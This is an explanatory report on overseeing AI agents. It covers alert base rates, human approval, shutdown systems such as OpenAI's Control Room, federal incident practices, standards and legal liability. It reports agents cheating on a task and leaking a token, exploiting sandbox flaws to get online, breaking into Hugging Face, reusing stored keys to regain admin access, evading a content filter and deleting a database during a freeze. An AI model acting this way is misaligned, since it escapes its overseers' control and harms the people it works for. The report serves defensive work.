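A detector that watches tool calls has the same difficulty with rare attacks as a classifier that screens bug reports, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls in a year, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- It flags 99 of the 100 malicious calls.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless calls, which is 9,999.
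- Of the 10,098 alerts, about 1% are real.

At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work.

Automatic blocking avoids this labour, but every false alarm then interrupts an agent. If each tool call has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, a legitimate task that takes 200 calls has only about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of finishing without interruption. Blocked agents also tend to look for workarounds, as Goel's agent did when it repeatedly tried to get around the content filter.

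Blocking therefore suits checks that almost never flag harmless calls, such as a rule that refuses any address missing from the allowlist, or a search for the company's own tokens in anything the agent sends out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions an internal OpenAI model that published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. A search for the exact token might have stopped this, unless the model had disguised it.

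A less certain detector works better if the company uses it only on dangerous types of call. Suppose 5,000 of the million calls start a pipeline, and 50 of these are malicious. The same detector would flag about 50 malicious calls and about 50 harmless ones, so about half of its alerts would be real. The company can get a similar result by sending the 10,098 alerts from checking every call to a second detector of the same quality, which would leave about 198 alerts, roughly half of them real. But this assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, and if one language model wrongly flags a harmless command, another may well do the same.

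OpenAI uses several such stages for its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass suspicious cases to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a case reaches people. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A customer who rents a model over the network cannot inspect its internal activity and can monitor only the tool calls and whatever text the provider returns.

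A sequence of calls can also do harm even if each call looks harmless. The repair agent reads configuration files, writes tests and starts the pipeline in many legitimate tasks, and it may need only those actions to create a back door. OpenAI says that when models work for days at a time, checking their actions one by one no longer shows what they are trying to do. One of its models spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could open a pull request on a public GitHub repository, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on.

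### Asking a person first

Human approval works well when the request shows that something is wrong. A programmer who sees a command to delete the live customer database will probably refuse it. Priya would notice if a fix for apostrophes had turned into a rewrite of every customer's record. She is much less likely to spot a well-disguised back door in 300 lines of code, and she has little chance if she sees only the agent's summary. A hijacked agent can leave the harmful part out of its summary, so the harness should show her the exact command or the changed lines.

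Approval fatigue, the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about, sets in when people get too many requests to read. If the repair agent handles 20 bugs a day with 200 tool calls each, asking about every call produces 4,000 requests a day, which would take about 11 hours to review at ten seconds each. The problem is worse because attacks are rare. If 100 calls in a million are malicious, someone who approves everything without reading it is right 99.99% of the time, so people learn that reading is a waste of effort.

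Human review can fail for reasons other than too many requests. OpenAI's staff understood the alert of 27 June but let the run continue, so a clearer rule about when to stop would have helped more than reducing the number of alerts.

A better design would have the repair agent ask for approval once per bug, after it finishes the patch and before the pipeline runs it. Priya's team would then make 20 decisions a day, which would take a little over three hours at ten minutes each. The company could let the agent edit files and run tests freely, because the company can discard the container or branch. It should require approval for deleting data, changing access rules or adding a new outside package.

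It is sometimes hard to tell whether a step can be undone. The company can reinstall the previous version of its product, but it can't recall a private file that has left the network, so a single web request may need more caution than a hundred edits. Approval also takes time. A bug report that arrives at three in the morning would have to wait until somebody starts work, which is acceptable for an apostrophe error but perhaps not for a failure that has taken the product offline.

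Companies can have a model handle routine approval requests. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model examines each tool call that needs extra permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user. Users get fewer questions, but text that deceives the first model may also reach the second. A fixed rule that always sends certain steps to a person doesn't have that weakness.

### Stopping the repair agent

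If the company stops the harness, the model gets no more turns. But a command already running in the container continues, the session's tokens remain valid, and the pipeline keeps installing whatever the agent gave it. The company would have to halt the pipeline first, then the harness and the container, and cancel the tokens. It should also copy the container before the platform destroys it, because some evidence may exist nowhere else.

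Saul (2026), who manages AWS's incident response team for customers, advises companies to list every role, key and account an agent uses, and to decide in advance which of them they can isolate without breaking production. If the repair agent's owner disabled the deployment role in a panic, its programmers could not release anything either, but cancelling the agent's own pipeline token would affect only the agent.

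OpenAI had reported by 23 July that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but it later found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Stopping an agent also doesn't delete what it has stored. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator access.

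The commentator Goryachev notes that a company can revoke an agent's credentials and take it offline in its own systems, but the provider makes decisions about the underlying model. Goryachev would also ask who may stop an agent outside office hours and when the company last tested the shutdown procedure from start to finish.

### A failed shutdown and OpenAI's changes

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Until then it had concentrated on its internal coding agents and its largest training runs. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default that failed in June, which was to let activity continue when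 in doubt.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with knowledge of that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one. Outside testers from METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended its coverage.

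On 20 September 2026, the new arrangements detected an agent that had got online but failed to stop it automatically. The agent, which was running in a training sandbox, used a gap in the filtering of name lookups to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts.

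OpenAI responded by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that model output stops within 35 seconds of a stop order.

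The system behind this limit is called Control Room. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of a job that has to stop.
2. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

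The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permission checks and reuses them for a short time. At the response times of 0.5 to 3 seconds reported for the healthcare agents, an agent could get about 12 to 70 more responses during that delay, or fewer if its tools are slow. Refusing further output does not stop a program that the agent has already started, so the company still needs to cut off the execution environment.

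OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the control system goes down, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker or an agent gains nothing by disabling the switch, but an ordinary fault can halt all the research that depends on it. The repair agent could fail closed without much harm because most bugs can wait an hour, but a hospital's agent might not be able to.

Stan also reports that experts have doubts about such switches, because large models run in many data centres that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and a developer may not control all of them. Control Room partly avoids this problem by requiring every job to get permission in the same way. However, it covers OpenAI's research, and the services that customers use have separate arrangements. A company that rents a model from OpenAI should therefore not assume that somebody can stop its agent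 in 35 seconds.

### The ten federal practices

The October 2026 document from NIST, NSA and CISA that defines control incidents also sets out ten voluntary practices for handling them. The last column of the table applies these practices to the repair agent.

| Stage | Practice | For the repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Remove the pipeline token; restrict the network |
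| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel response readiness | Decide who may stop the agent at night, and rehearse it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Watch for new addresses and unusual file reads |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Plant a harmless test attack; protect the log |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Copy the container before it disappears |
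| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Halt the pipeline, harness and container |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap and test it before the next session |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell customers who received the bad patch |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Report a serious incident |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what other companies can use |

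Much of the first practice is ordinary security advice, such as least privilege and network allowlists, but some of it responds directly to the summer's incidents. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents, which would have removed the message board on OpenAI's package server. They tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also want a written policy that links defined situations to planned responses, with software to enforce it. OpenAI's automatic response failed on 20 September, so the drills recommended under the second practice are at least as important as the policy.

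The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices focus particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The repair agent's owner is therefore a secondary reader, but it can still use most of the list. If it rents the model, the advice on protecting copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is probably irrelevant.

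The news site CyberScoop covered federal advice on sandboxes in the same week. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) names the same three agencies and quotes sentences from the ten practices word for word, so this is the same document. Johnson reads it as a warning against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the sentence quoted in support recommends only that both people and AI systems test the controls before use.

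The broader warning would conflict with industry practice. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The figures for a million tool calls show why. People can realistically review the few cases that remain after automatic filtering and check samples of what the filters let through.

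Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, a company that sells incident response for cloud systems, so the victims of such attacks are potential customers. The eighth practice does call for coordination with affected parties, and the second includes a channel for outsiders to report harm. But both are tasks for the organisation whose agent caused the damage, and both depend on somebody noticing it. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-in when Anthropic contacted them. A company in their position would have to rely on general guidance for cyberattacks, such as the NIST incident-response guide that the ten practices build on.

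## Standards and official guidance for agent security

Most of what governments have published on agent security is voluntary, including the ten federal incident practices. Guidance, technical standards, certification and regulation place different obligations on a company, although people often call voluntary documents like these "standards".

| | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows from ignoring it |
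|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government agency or industry group | Usually nobody | Nothing directly, though a customer or court may later ask why |
| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees drawn largely from industry | The company, its customers or a test laboratory | Products may not work together, and buyers may refuse them |
| Certification | The owner of a scheme, usually on the basis of an existing standard | An outside auditor or laboratory | The company gets no certificate, or loses the one it has |
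| Regulation | A legislature or regulator | The regulator and the courts | Fines, orders or exclusion from a market |

A document can move from one row to another. For example, guidance becomes binding on a supplier once a customer writes it into a contract. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to take part in the US work on agents early, because the results may later influence procurement requirements and supervision.

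### What a certificate can establish

A certificate covers a defined scope as of a particular date. An auditor who certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, checks how the company assesses risks and assigns responsibilities, but doesn't test the company's agents by attacking them. A cloud provider's certificate may cover its data centres and virtual machines, but it won't cover the pipeline token that a customer gives to a repair agent.

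A certificate for the agent itself would need a test with a pass mark. Suppose a laboratory certifies any agent that resists 1,000 planted instructions in a row. If these were independent samples of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attacks' success rate would be about 0.3%. But if the laboratory made 100 variants of each of only ten templates, and results for variants of one template have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 attacks carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20 independent ones. The bound then rises to about 14%. According to NIST, its report AI 800-3 argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis, which here would include the assumed correlation.

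Certificates also go out of date. An auditor may test an agent in March and the developer may replace its model in June. Even if the agent doesn't change, attackers keep inventing new methods. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A certificate would fit that approach better if it expired quickly and the agent had to be retested whenever its model or tools changed.

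### NIST's agent programme

NIST writes standards and guidelines but does not regulate. Its centre for testing AI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By 16 October 2026, the date of the incident practices, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

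The second renaming almost certainly follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST updated its web page on the subject the next day. The centre's work appears to have changed little. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats much of the mandate that the Department of Commerce gave CAISI in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre evaluates models under voluntary agreements, helps industry write voluntary standards and represents US interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

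*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. In December, some agencies were still using "AI", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A company looking for federal advice on agents therefore has to search for both terms.

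In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on securing AI agents, with responses due by 9 March. The AI Agent Standards Initiative followed in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, lists three aims:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and US leadership in international standards bodies
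- supporting open-source protocols for agents
- research on agent security and identity.

The initiative is partly intended to encourage the adoption of agents. NIST warned that a lack of confidence in agents, and in their ability to work together, could lead to "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption".

NIST has since published much more that is relevant to agents, though not all of it comes from the initiative. Besides the identity project and the incident practices, it has issued AI 800-3 and a report on monitoring AI after deployment. In November it published a report on a workshop about incidents, which drew more than 400 participants. The report lists an update of NIST's general guide to responding to cyberattacks as future work. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of a broader framework for managing risk, the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework.

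These publications give companies advice, findings and drafts to comment on, but none is a finished technical standard for agents. That isn't surprising after ten months, since standards committees often take years. For now, the repair agent's owner can use the publications to plan controls but cannot cite any of them as proof that the agent is secure.

### The draft taxonomy of attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102; Hamin, 2026), which sorts and names attacks on AI systems. Its five authors include researchers from NIST, Northeastern University and the UK AI Security Institute. The draft updates a series whose previous edition appeared in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments close on 18 December.

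The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of machine learning involved, the stage in the system's life at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the example of the planted report about apostrophes, the attack happens after deployment. The attacker wants private files, can write text that the agent will read, and knows little about the harness. Someone who corrupts the model's training data attacks at an earlier stage and needs quite different access.

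Stating all this makes test results easier to compare, because a success rate means little until the reader knows what kind of attacker achieved it. The Gray Swan contestants, for example, knew far more about their targets than a stranger filing bug reports does.

Official definitions of "control incident" are not yet consistent. In the October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA exclude actions directed by an attacker. NSA's press release about the document defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A successful prompt injection would count under that wording. Two companies could therefore suffer the same attack but report different numbers of incidents because they used different official definitions.

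The taxonomy is meant to inform later standards, so its categories may last much longer than its examples. But naming an attack doesn't establish how well an agent has to resist it, so those standards will still have to set a pass mark.

### The NSA's security centre

The National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center is mainly a new name for the artificial intelligence security centre that the agency announced in September 2023, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). It looks for weaknesses in AI systems, works with companies and researchers, and promotes good security practice. Its mission covers only national security systems and the companies that supply the US military, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

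The centre can draw on intelligence about foreign attackers, which NIST and industry groups mostly lack. Its position within the agency is less certain, because it belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the future of that unit was unclear. One of the five new mission centres is for AI. The repair agent's owner will probably deal with the security centre only through its publications, unless the owner sells software to the military.

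### Guidance from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the most detailed government guidance for organisations that use agents. The directorate wrote it with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and the table gives their examples beside similar problems in the repair agent.

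| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' example | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone takes over its identity | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's right to approve payments | A stranger's report leads to misuse of the pipeline token |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on an old permission check when it opens customer accounts | A token issued for one bug still works during the next |
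| Behaviour | The agent acts in an unexpected or harmful way | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts | The agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing one another vague tasks until one selects a malicious tool | A test-writing agent passes on planted instructions |
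| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents process a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake | The log shows the patch but not the report behind it |

The agencies' categories overlap. They put prompt injection under behaviour, although an attacker causes it, and their scenario about privilege involves a confused deputy. Like Goel's list, theirs is more useful as a checklist than as a way to count incidents.

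The agencies' advice on low-risk tasks is stricter in the introduction than in the rest of the guidance. In the introduction, they say organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". In the conclusion, they recommend beginning with such tasks and deploying agents gradually, and elsewhere they describe increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. The two positions can be reconciled if "only" applies to the present and the phases to a time when the evidence is better. However, readers will find a ban on other tasks if they read only the introduction, and a plan for expanding agents' use over time if they read only the section on deployment.

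The repair agent's current design fails the low-risk test because the agent reads private code and can change a live product. Without the pipeline token it would be closer to passing, but it would still read sensitive code. A company that followed the introduction literally could use the agent only for tasks such as correcting public documentation. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive job needs an agent, because removing a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

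Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The reasoning depends on three premises: agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, current tests cannot reliably rule this out, and the possible damage outweighs the work of containment. The summer's incidents support the first premise. In support of the second, the agencies say that the limits of current tests can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

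Whether the third premise holds depends on the organisation. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and no plausible saving would justify risking a disaster with an agent that can switch off a power station. For a small software company, the savings and risks are more closely balanced. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, tight restrictions made coding agents less successful and more expensive. Such a company might reasonably accept some inefficient containment around its pipeline, but much less around a disposable container. Reversibility is the most useful of the agencies' priorities here because it helps identify where restrictions are worth their drawbacks.

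Some of the agencies' controls should be used with more caution than the guidance conveys. The agencies recommend that agents check one another's work and that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. If all the agents run on the same model, one planted text may deceive them all. The agencies also list outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need a person's approval. For the repair agent, an allowlist would work better, because asking a person to approve every package download would soon cause approval fatigue.

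### Industry, European and Asian frameworks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. The risks range from agent goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection, to rogue agents. The list gives developers and security staff common names for problems and a starting point for design reviews. A company cannot strictly comply with it, because it lists risks without setting criteria for passing.

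The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers something closer to certification. Its AI Controls Matrix lists security measures that customers can ask a provider about, and its public registry separates providers that assessed themselves from those that paid for an outside audit. Customers have reason to check which kind of assessment a provider has, since a self-assessment may be no more than a completed questionnaire.

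The Model Context Protocol is an ordinary technical standard that lets two programs exchange messages if both follow it. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. This makes the protocol less dependent on one model developer. A server can pass a test of message formatting and still send a poisoned tool description.

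The European standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on a British government code of practice and covers AI in general, so companies have to work out what the requirements mean for an agent with shell access. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management, and the older ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. Companies can be certified against both, but neither sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection.

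Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. Its recommendations are to limit an agent's powers before deployment, hold people accountable for the agent, apply technical controls and prepare users. The six agencies put more weight on avoiding sensitive work, while Singapore lets organisations choose an agent's tasks based on a risk assessment. The repair agent's owner could defend its choice of task more easily under Singapore's framework, provided it had recorded the assessment.

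### What an auditor could test

An auditor can test a requirement if two competent people would usually agree on whether the agent meets it. Several of the six agencies' recommendations are testable in this sense, and the repair agent as designed fails the first three in the table.

| Demand | Possible test | Repair agent as designed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot write to its logs | Try to add a false entry from the container | Fails, because the container's role can write to the log |
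| A person approves high-impact actions | Submit a harmless bug and see whether the pipeline starts without approval | Fails |
| The agent uses only approved tools and versions | File a bug that appears to need an unlisted package | Fails |
| Credentials expire when the job ends | Try a session's tokens an hour later | Depends on how the company issues them |
| The agent cannot change its own permissions | Try to widen its role directly, then through a build script | Probably passes the direct attempt, but may fail through the pipeline |
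| The company can return to a known good version | Reinstall last week's product in a drill | Should pass, though this would not recover stolen files |

Other demands are too vague to audit as written:

- "Robust" checking of inputs has no clear meaning for a bug report, which can contain any text.
- Trusted sources for components are hard to identify, as the Trivy attack showed.
- Tool descriptions should avoid persuasive language, but reviewers may disagree about whether "the fastest way to search reports" is persuasive.
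- The minimum privileges for a task are unclear if nobody knows what the task will involve.
- Monitoring an agent's internal reasoning may be impossible for a company that rents its model.

A company can turn some of these into tests by choosing a narrower claim. It could plant 300 varied instructions in copies of old bug reports and require that no configuration file leaves the container, rather than promise robust input checks. For privileges, it could apply the method from *Aletheia* to last year's bugs. The results would depend on which reports and bugs the company chose, so an auditor should see how it selected them.

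Companies may do what is easy to test and neglect the rest. The repair agent could satisfy every row of the table and still write a patch containing a back door, which a tired programmer then approves. An auditor can confirm that the programmer clicked "approve", but to judge whether the programmer understood the patch, the auditor would need something like a test that plants back doors and records how often reviewers find them.

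### Adapt the old standards or write new ones?

The six agencies want organisations to deal with agents inside their existing security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, since they run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same attacks. NIST is also adapting its own documents. The programme of a January 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026) includes a profile that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI, a second profile for secure software development, and "control overlays", which adjust a general catalogue of security measures for a particular use.

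Recent incidents strongly support adapting existing standards to agents. The Trivy attack began with a credential that had not been revoked, a shared credential helped OpenAI's agents communicate, and an open connection let Anthropic's agents reach real companies. Auditors already know how to check for all three problems. A company that adapts an existing standard can also keep its staff, tools and contracts. A separate standard for agents might lead it to secure the model carefully but overlook the build server.

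The case for agent-specific standards is that older standards rely on assumptions that no longer hold. Many access rules depend on somebody being able to list in advance what a program will do. Separation of duties works because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud, but two sessions of one model may well make the same mistake. Prompt injection, unlike most software flaws, also has no patch. The six agencies accept part of this case, noting that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents and that existing lists of threats may miss some attacks unique to agents.

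These arguments apply to different controls. The existing standards, with small changes, are probably enough for networks, credentials, logs and packages. New requirements are needed for testing resistance to injection, deciding which actions a model may take without approval, and responding when an agent exceeds its scope without an attacker's involvement. The October practices already combine existing standards with new material. They refer throughout to NIST's general cybersecurity framework, but they also define a new kind of incident because the old definitions did not cover what had happened.

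### Would early standards do harm?

An early standard could entrench poor practice. If a standards body had made injection classifiers compulsory in 2025, companies would have spent money on a defence that Nasr and colleagues' tuned attacks usually beat. Some might have felt safe enough to leave the pipeline token in place. Something similar happened with passwords. Many organisations followed official advice to make staff change them every few months, and kept doing so after NIST dropped the recommendation in 2017, because the rule had spread into contracts and audit checklists.

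A standard can reduce this risk by specifying results instead of products. The rule "The agent cannot start the pipeline without approval" will still make sense after the software that enforces it changes. A standard that requires a result on prompt injection also needs a test for it, and developers can train their models on any test that stays the same. The standard would therefore need new attacks for every assessment and an expiry date.

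The other worry is that standards favour large, established companies, which can afford to send engineers to committees, where they may propose whatever their own products already do. Certification also has fixed costs. A $50,000 audit would take 5% of a company's annual revenue if it had sales of $1 million, but only 0.005% if it had sales of $1 billion. Pillsbury's advice to engage early is sensible for its clients, but the companies that can follow it may end up with rules that suit them.

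A lack of standards can also favour established companies. Buyers who cannot compare agents will often choose a familiar name, and a small supplier may have to answer a different security questionnaire for every customer. An open protocol such as MCP also lets a new company connect to existing tools without negotiating with each owner. The effect on competition therefore depends heavily on what a standard requires and what it costs to show compliance. Free public tests and cheap self-assessment for low-risk agents would help small companies. Outside audits could be reserved for agents that can do serious damage.

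There is good reason to set a few narrow requirements now, such as separate identities for agents, logs that the agent cannot alter, and approval before irreversible actions. These requirements rest on decades of experience with other software, and a company can test them without knowing how the next model will behave. A certificate that an agent "resists prompt injection" would be premature, because there is no agreement yet on which attacks to test or how many may succeed.

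## Legal responsibility and the powers of regulators

A company can ignore voluntary guidance on agents without breaking the law, but it may still have to pay if its agent harms someone. Shared responsibility is the contractual division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, or to obey a court order. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened to someone entitled to ask, such as a customer or a regulator.

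Suppose the company had used Amazon's Code Interpreter before April 2026, and an attacker had used the flaw in name lookups to steal its files. AWS had promised the network isolation that failed. It makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection and for the permissions they grant, but the role that could read every file came from AWS's starter kit, so this division of duties does not settle who was at fault. The company would be accountable to its customers either way, because they dealt only with the company.

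The company's claim against AWS would then depend on the rest of the contract. Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, if the company paid $40,000 that year and the theft cost it $2 million, it could recover at most about 2% of its loss. Model developers often promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover stolen files.

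An AI agent cannot be liable, because software is not a legal person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about refunds, and ordered the airline to pay. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can also form a contract that binds the companies using them, even if no person has reviewed it.

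### A planted report leaks other people's data

Suppose the company sells its product to shops, and a planted bug report makes the repair agent send a stranger a file listing 2,000 shoppers. The shops can claim under their contracts if the company promised them reasonable security. The shoppers have no contract with the company, so they need another basis for a claim.

To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused them harm. Some US courts test reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If keeping shoppers' data away from the agent costs $20,000 a year, and there is a 5% yearly chance of a leak costing $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year and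 the company should have paid for the precaution. Nobody knows the actual probability, but after so many official warnings the company could hardly argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

Lawyers disagree more about what counts as harm. US courts are divided over whether people can sue when someone has taken their data but not yet misused it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more favourable to the shoppers. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security, but that the organisation in charge of the data must prove its security was adequate. In this example, that organisation is probably the shop, which would ask the software company for evidence. The shop would also have 72 hours to notify the authorities,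 unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers destroyed data but leaves leaks to data-protection law. In the United States, a claimant often has to show that a safer design was practical. The shoppers might point to CaMeL as a safer design, because it keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. The supplier could reply that CaMeL completes fewer tasks and is poorly suited to the repair agent's job.

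### An agent deletes its owner's database

When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a freeze, the immediate loss fell on him as the customer. The contract matters most in such a case. A supplier that sells a "freeze" setting and fails to enforce it has probably broken its promise. If the customer only typed an instruction not to change anything, the supplier can argue that it never guaranteed the agent would follow it.

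A negligence claim adds little, because many US courts do not let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for a purely financial loss. Even where the claim is possible, the supplier would argue that the customer should have kept a backup and withheld the live database's password.

The deletion could be a data breach under the GDPR even though nobody stole anything, because the definition includes accidental loss and destruction. The owner might have to notify the authorities if the lost records described people and their loss put those people at risk.

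The new directive allows claims only by individuals, and excludes data used for professional purposes. A person whose agent deletes family photographs may therefore have a claim, while a company that loses its customer database does not. It is unclear whether a single bad deletion proves a defect, since models are widely known to make mistakes. The directive lets a court presume a defect when an obvious malfunction causes the damage during ordinary use, and deleting a database during a freeze on changes seems to be such a malfunction.

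### A test agent breaks into another company

Contract and product liability are least useful to a victim like Hugging Face. It had not agreed to be a target in OpenAI's test, and most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market. Negligence fits better, since OpenAI had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. Hugging Face had not sued by early October, and others brought the first cases.

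Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke the state's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The computer crime law forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission", or causing such access. A separate California law, in force since January, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

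Even with one defence barred, LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards. LASST can point to the earlier warnings, but knowing that agents had got online is different from knowing that they were breaking into Hugging Face. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It seeks court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

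California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

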